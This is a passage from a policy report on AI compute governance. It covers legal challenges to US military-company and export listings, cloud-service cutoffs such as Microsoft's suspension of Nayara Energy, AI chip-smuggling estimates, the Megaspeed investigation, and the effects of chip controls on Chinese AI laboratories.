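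The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required a rational connection between the facts and the conclusion, and found none. It also held that a company is "affiliated" with the Chinese military only if it is under effective or common control, and that Xiaomi was not. The judge blocked the designation on 12 March 2021, three days before the restrictions were due to begin. Thompson Hine's *DOD Agrees to Drop Chinese Company from CCMC List* (2021) reports that the Pentagon agreed in May to drop the listing. The court formally cancelled it two weeks later.

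The Constitution offers a second route, which Congress can't close by exempting an agency from ordinary review. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted US Navy airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them within 90 days. Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but nobody had told it what the evidence was. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) held that this violated due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat.

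Three decisions in August 2026 tested the Pentagon's current list of Chinese military companies:

- On 7 August a district judge blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).
- On 14 August, in the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the drone maker DJI lost its due process claim. It had argued only that the label was driving away business, and the court thought a company that still led its market had not lost enough. DJI won on a different point, because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The court sent the case back.
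- On 18 August the lidar maker Hesai won its due process claim in the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). It had argued that the listing automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts. The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before deciding, but left the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected the mistake.

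In the Hesai decision, the D.C. Circuit relied on a Supreme Court case from 1971 that closely resembles a compute restriction. A Wisconsin police chief had put up signs in every liquor shop in town forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing before the signs went up. An American developer whose name went out to every chip seller and cloud provider could make the same argument. A foreign developer might not be able to, because US courts have held that foreign organisations with no property or presence in the country have no due process rights.

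The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ownership or move assets into new firms. The court wasn't persuaded, since Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, but it accepted that a specific risk of evasion could justify acting before giving notice. That exception would matter more for compute, because a developer with two weeks' warning could finish a training run or copy its model to another country. The authority could freeze the dangerous activity at once and hold the hearing within days, as courts do with temporary restraining orders.

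Companies that have done nothing wrong also need quick rulings. Xiaomi got its injunction six weeks after suing, but Ralls waited about 22 months for its appeal ruling and Hesai about 27, and a chip may be a generation out of date by then.

### Ending service without destroying the customer's work

Closing a cloud account can do more harm than refusing a sale, because the customer may lose its models, its data and the service it provides to its own users, while a refused buyer keeps its money and whatever it already owned. The rules therefore need to treat stopping the computation separately from taking away the files.

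Stopping a training run does little permanent damage, because developers regularly save copies of its state and can resume from the last one. Deleting that copy may destroy months of work, so a law should forbid the provider to delete anything until the appeals are over. Storing 5 petabytes costs $100,000 a month at about $20 per terabyte, so the authority would also have to let the restricted customer keep paying for storage.

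The time a customer needs to collect its files depends on their size. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and downloading it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. Five petabytes of training data would take 46 days over the same connection. The EU's Data Act gives customers who switch cloud providers at least 30 days after the move to retrieve their data, which is a reasonable minimum for a company that is restricted only because of its parent company.

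Those 27 minutes are a problem when an authority suspects a developer of training a dangerous model. From the start, the provider would have to stop the developer from copying the model, but still let it retrieve its payroll records, emails and perhaps its data. If the developer won its appeal, it would get the model back intact.

A third group, the customer's own users, did nothing wrong and may include hospitals or banks. When Anthropic shut off two models in June 2026, foreign customers got no warning. A wind-down rule could let a restricted company keep serving existing users for a month or two but not train anything new. This would be too lenient if the finished model were itself dangerous.

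The notice should include the rule that applies and the facts that triggered it. The Singaporean company from the earlier examples can't respond if it is told only that it "failed a compliance check", but if the provider tells it that a Chinese company owns 60 percent of its shares, it can send a share register showing that the Chinese company sold them in March. If the evidence is secret, the authority could at least give the company a summary and let a security-cleared lawyer see the rest.

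### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which owns about 8 percent of India's oil-refining capacity and is 49 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's services around 22 July, according to Particle News' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing*. Employees lost access to their email, their collaboration tools and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions* reports that Nayara got no warning and no transition plan, although it had paid for its licences in full.

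Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and announced the suit on 28 July. It asked for an interim injunction and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before the hearing. It told reporters that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The court then closed the case. Nayara described this as a ruling in its favour, but the judges had no need to decide whether Microsoft had been right to suspend service.

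Microsoft had reason to be cautious, because EU sanctions apply to business that foreign companies do at least partly within the EU, and they forbid supplying listed companies with "economic resources", which could plausibly include software. But if Microsoft could lawfully restore the services after eight days, it could probably have consulted EU officials before suspending them. A short grace period in the sanctions, with an official whom providers could ask, might have prevented the dispute.

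Nayara had bigger problems than the cut-off. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says the refinery had to reduce production because it lacked storage for its fuel, and that shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Nayara was also better able to fight back than most companies would be, because it is important in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business. A ten-person start-up might have run out of money before it could get legal help.

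### When two governments give opposite orders

Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service, and India's foreign ministry had said that the country doesn't recognise unilateral sanctions. But India didn't forbid Microsoft from complying with the EU's sanctions. Some governments do pass blocking statutes, which prohibit companies from obeying particular foreign laws.

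The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and lets those harmed sue for damages. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company can normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court also allowed for cases in which keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. The statute doesn't list US chip controls, but the EU could add them.

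China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies or citizens, and it lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking this law.

A cloud provider that must drop a Chinese-owned customer under US law could be sued in China for doing so. It will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more. A Japanese operator with no Chinese business would follow US law to keep its supply of NVIDIA chips, while a company with factories in Shenzhen would have a harder choice. Some firms will avoid the choice by never accepting Chinese customers, so a blocking law can increase the overcompliance it was supposed to prevent.

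American allies also object. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing foreign development. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through American cloud providers could make it harder for those companies to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. Those governments may reasonably wonder whether the United States could cut off their access to computing.

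The best way to resolve these conflicts is for the host country to issue the order itself. If Japan's government ordered the Osaka operator to drop a customer, the operator would be obeying local law, and the customer could appeal to a Japanese court. This is slower, and Japan might refuse. For urgent cases, the two governments could agree in advance that the provider may suspend service for a few weeks while they consult.

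### Who gets to decide who computes

Officials who can deny compute could gain power over politics. If newspapers, campaigns and businesses come to depend on AI, an official could silence or bankrupt them by cutting off their compute. US law already grants most of the powers needed to do this: BIS can send a confidential letter without consulting other departments, keep a name on a list because one department objects to removing it, and avoid ordinary court review. An abusive government might also be able to cut off a critic without a formal restriction, by opening an inquiry into the critic's owners, letting providers hear about it, and relying on them to overcomply.

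A few cloud companies can already deny AI developers access to compute. Their contracts often let them suspend customers with little explanation, and some of them compete with the developers they serve. Public rules could require them to give reasons. But a government order binds every provider, whereas a customer suspended by one company can at least try another. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition because their proposal covers only very large workloads.

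The same narrowness is the best protection against political abuse. A restriction that starts at thousands of chips doesn't apply to a newspaper that uses a few. This protection lasts only as long as the threshold stays high, so the threshold should be set in a statute, not in a regulation that the officials who enforce the restriction can change.

Supporters of restrictions also point out that leaving compute unrestricted could concentrate power even more, if one company or state built AI that nobody else could match. Whether that outweighs the danger of abuse depends partly on how much one trusts courts to restrain the government. A government that ignores its courts could send soldiers to a data centre even if there were no compute law, but a chip registry would help it find the data centres, and cloud providers' records would help it identify whose work they run.

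Collecting less information would reduce that danger and protect ordinary privacy. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be and how they would keep their information secure. They suggest that monitoring built into chips should record only a few things, such as whether a training run passed a threshold, and not the training data. They expect companies to resist even that, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a judge could rule, so American courts have still not settled whether the government can make a company build such access.

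## What controls have stopped so far

A restriction is worth the mistakes and lawsuits that come with it only if it keeps compute from the people it targets. After four years of US chip controls, nobody knows how much compute they have blocked, because smugglers hide their sales and Chinese companies that rent chips abroad seldom disclose how many. The available figures come from court cases, leaked contracts, black-market prices and guesses about what investigators have missed.

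### Estimates of smuggled chips

*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) cited press reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Chinese companies may have bought some of them lawfully before the controls began.

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked mainly from reported cases, and the range is wide because the total depends heavily on how many cases they assumed went unreported.

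In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of banned NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, so the figure covers only deals they could document. At the prices they found, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

Repair volumes are indirect evidence of how many NVIDIA AI chips are in use in China. Reuters reported the same month that one Chinese company was repairing up to 500 of them a month. If chips there failed as often as Meta's did, about 6 percent a year, 500 repairs a month would imply close to 100,000 chips in use. But 500 was the company's upper figure, and some of the chips were older models that China had imported lawfully.

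US prosecutors allege that one scheme aimed to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion. At $250,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that comes to 50,000 to 80,000 chips. If the allegation is right, the low end of the 2024 range is probably too low, even if the scheme ran for several years.

Criminal cases reveal only the smugglers who get caught. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also says export penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but doesn't explain the calculation. That increase is hard to reconcile with BIS's record penalty, the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023, when Biden was president.

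Random inspections would give a much better estimate. Schneider and colleagues proposed 5,000 a year, for less than $5 million. If inspectors found all 5,000 chips in place, they could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.06 percent of the chips they sampled from were missing. For the 3.36 million chips with small or unknown owners, that limit would be about 2,000 chips. BIS has never published a survey like this.

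### What the black-market price shows

The Financial Times found Chinese dealers selling racks of eight B200s for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or up to about $489,000. That is roughly 50 percent above the American price, the same markup as in the earlier $10 million shipment example.

A 50 percent premium suggests that chips are scarce in China but available to buyers with enough money. If the controls had no effect, competition between smugglers would have removed most of the premium, and if no chips got through, there would be no regular market price to report. The same racks had cost more than 4 million yuan in May 2025, so supply may have been catching up with demand by July. The price can't be used to work out how many chips were sold.

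### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's figures, China owns 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 percent. If China also owned every chip whose owner is small or unknown, its share would be 22 percent, which is an extreme upper limit.

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025), put China's share of computing performance at 15 percent and the United States' at 75 percent. It used public sources to identify about 500 clusters, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Since many Chinese owners keep their clusters secret, neither study can rule out a larger Chinese share.

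Both figures also leave out most of what Chinese companies rent abroad. A subsidiary of Alibaba has prepaid about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 80,000 H100s for three years. Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

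The licence records released in November 2026 are better evidence that the controls withhold many chips from China. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, three times as many as Epoch estimates it owns. Some may have inflated their requests because they expected officials to cut them, and two sellers may have applied to supply the same buyer. Even if real demand were half as large, it would exceed Epoch's estimate of China's stock.

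### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, received some of Alibaba's $4.2 billion. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, two years earlier. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China, suppliers needed a licence for every advanced chip they sold the company.

Singapore's government says that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairwoman and one of its key controllers. Police there investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence. But The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Megaspeed says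 she left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

These findings show that the first missing safeguard was an independent check of who owned and controlled the customer. They don't establish whether the company was restricted, because a Chinese citizen who personally controls a Singapore company is not a parent company headquartered in China.

Reuters later obtained 110 internal entries recording about $13.3 billion in contracts and other transactions from 2024 and 2025. The total includes loans, deposits and overlapping deals, so it is far from a measure of what Megaspeed spent on chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest hardware orders:

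| Hardware | Value of orders | Chips, if each server held 8 and each rack 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,450 H100 servers | $843 million | 27,600 |
| 3,066 H200 servers | $746 million | about 24,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | about 17,900 |

The chip counts are inferences from the prices. The GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each, which is roughly the price of a rack of 72 chips. The documents do not show hardware reaching China, and Reuters couldn't establish which orders suppliers filled, who used the machines or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences.

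Megaspeed appears to have bought some of its servers to rent to Alibaba. It ordered 2,248 H200 servers in one transaction, and a separate $445 million agreement, listed among its Alibaba deals, covers the same number of computing modules. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, so no safeguard failed in this case.

The amounts were far above today's limit. One supplement to the Alibaba agreement added 44,820 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 717 million TPP, about 60 times the 12 million that now triggers a licence requirement. If it refers to 4-bit operations, it is still about 15 times the limit.

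Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed some of its largest orders with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The suspended Affiliates Rule exempts American companies, so it would not have restricted Aivres. Officials also had no registry they could use to add up Megaspeed's purchases from different suppliers.

### What sellers and officials checked

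Super Micro, an American server maker, stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. Its customer check seems to have worked. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, told Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance process, according to prosecutors cited in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). But a seller that refuses a suspicious customer has no general duty to warn BIS or other sellers, so the refusal stopped only Super Micro's own sales to Megaspeed.

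The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce and U.S. Department of Justice, Commerce asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Fortune reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different reason for the listing, saying that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. That refusal was a good reason to stop selling, but NVIDIA checked only after Megaspeed had placed billions of dollars of orders.

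In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments have not published their findings. The Justice Department then took over the case, and the Commerce Department paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Megaspeed could still try other suppliers. Its records show the $804 million GB300 order in July 2025, the month after NVIDIA's refusal. If the supplier filled that order, NVIDIA's ban did not bind the companies that build servers around its chips. NVIDIA now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and doesn't plan to sell to that company.

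BIS added seven companies, including Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). In its notice, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary ever diverted chips.

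BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier, because it needed only reasonable cause to suspect a risk. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting the suspects, which is a legitimate reason for delay, but delay leaves a suspected diverter free to keep buying. Sending "is informed" letters to suppliers might have been a compromise, but whether BIS sent any isn't publicly known.

### The charges and the link to Super Micro

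In March 2026 prosecutors charged Liaw, Sun and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former Super Micro sales manager, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. On 8 December they unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connects the case to Megaspeed for the first time, saying the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

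According to the indictment, Shao paid for servers meant for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. He allegedly used his companies to hide the real buyers, including a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say that Liaw kept helping Shao after Super Micro blocked Megaspeed, and that Liaw asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company.

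Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export control laws. The accusations against the others remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or NVIDIA. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

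If prosecutors are right, a good customer check failed because a senior insider helped the rejected customer buy under another name. To stop this, compliance staff would have needed the power to question orders that a co-founder supported and to trace the new buyer's money. The whistleblower bill had not passed, so an employee who suspected something could not expect a reward.

Inspections allegedly failed too. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports an allegation that the conspirators shipped the real servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas. The public accounts don't say that this happened during the visit to Megaspeed. Requiring each chip to authenticate itself would have exposed the replicas.

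So far, only two of the four people charged risk prison, because American police cannot arrest the other two.

### NVIDIA's answers

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but that NVIDIA had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said NVIDIA had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips and promised to find out whether it had. He also said diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at NVIDIA's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

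The indictment five days later describes orders that allegedly passed through a server maker and a front company. NVIDIA may not have known the real buyer, so the indictment does not prove that this testimony was false. But NVIDIA could have required its server makers to account for the chips they resold.

NVIDIA's legal position depends partly on what it knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters the Commerce Department sent NVIDIA. If those letters warned about Megaspeed, NVIDIA would find it harder to claim ignorance of later sales. The company has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations.

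NVIDIA profits from selling to large customers, which is a good reason not to leave the vetting of those customers entirely to the company.

### What shortage costs Chinese laboratories

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote far more to research.

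Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported this in November 2026, citing unnamed sources. Rented chips had softened much of the effect of earlier controls, and the forecast implies that Moonshot was releasing major models about every six months while those controls were in force.

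Laboratories have reasons to exaggerate shortages. They can blame a shortage for a disappointing model, and claiming one may persuade officials in either country to let more chips through. DeepSeek's technical report is somewhat stronger evidence than an interview, because it describes a weakness in the company's own product.

### How far behind their models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, though the strongest models overall were still American.

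A seven-month lag is much shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. The companies whose chips Epoch could trace, most of them American, own 14 times as many chips as China. If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, a laboratory with one-fourteenth as much would be about 23 months behind. A country's total compute is a crude guide to what one laboratory can use, but something is clearly making up for part of the shortage.

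Better algorithms could partly explain why Chinese models score close to American ones on benchmarks despite the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed to comply with the first US rules. Renting or smuggling chips and distilling American models would also help. The real gap may be larger than benchmarks show, because they don't measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

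### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

A Chinese company that can't buy from NVIDIA has to consider Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. In October 2025 NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The sales NVIDIA loses give Chinese chip designers revenue, engineers who know their software, and customers willing to put up with early faults.

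Production has been harder to expand than demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's processors, ordered through intermediaries. Huawei puts two pieces in each of its later chips, so this was enough for about a million chips.

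The United States restricts chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The chip controls create customers for Huawei, but the equipment controls make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet that demand. American policy may therefore have increased Chinese investment in AI chips while reducing the number China can make.

China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls. It set up a large national investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule. When the United States allowed H200 sales in 2026, the Chinese government told its companies to wait. This suggests it would have favoured domestic chips even without the controls, though they probably made it more determined and reluctant companies more willing to go along.

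### Why people draw opposite conclusions

Supporters and critics of the controls accept the same measurements but disagree about what would have happened without the controls. A supporter can argue that Chinese models would have caught up by now if the laboratories had received all the chips they asked for. A critic can argue that a seven-month lag is too little to show for four years of restrictions that helped create a competitor to NVIDIA.

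A seven-month delay may be valuable to someone who expects AI to change the military balance within a few years, but much less so to someone who expects a long competition, in which China's ability to make its own chips matters more than who leads in 2026.

Researchers could measure the short-term effect of the November 2026 rule by comparing laboratories that rent chips abroad with those that have chips in China, because the rule should hurt the first group more. If the first group's average gap between major releases grew from six months to 12, while the second group's grew from six to seven, the difference would suggest that the rule added about five months to the first group's gap. Researchers would need to record each laboratory's dependence on foreign rentals now, before companies rearrange their contracts. They would also have to allow for the concurrent American crackdown on distillation,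 which could slow the same laboratories. With so few laboratories, one unusually good model could change the result.

European developers can buy NVIDIA's best chips without these restrictions, yet their models generally trail the best Chinese ones. Access to chips is evidently not enough to produce a leading model. But Europe also differs from China in investment and talent, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a Chinese laboratory would do with unlimited chips.

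To test whether the controls sped up the growth of China's domestic chipmaking, researchers could compare Chinese producers' market share in AI processors with their share in chips that the United States left uncontrolled, such as those in cars and household appliances. China subsidises both. If the share in AI processors grew much faster after October 2022, the controls probably contributed. If both shares grew at similar rates, China's industrial policy would be the more likely cause. The comparison should count only chips made in Chinese factories, since Huawei's sales include chips made by TSMC.
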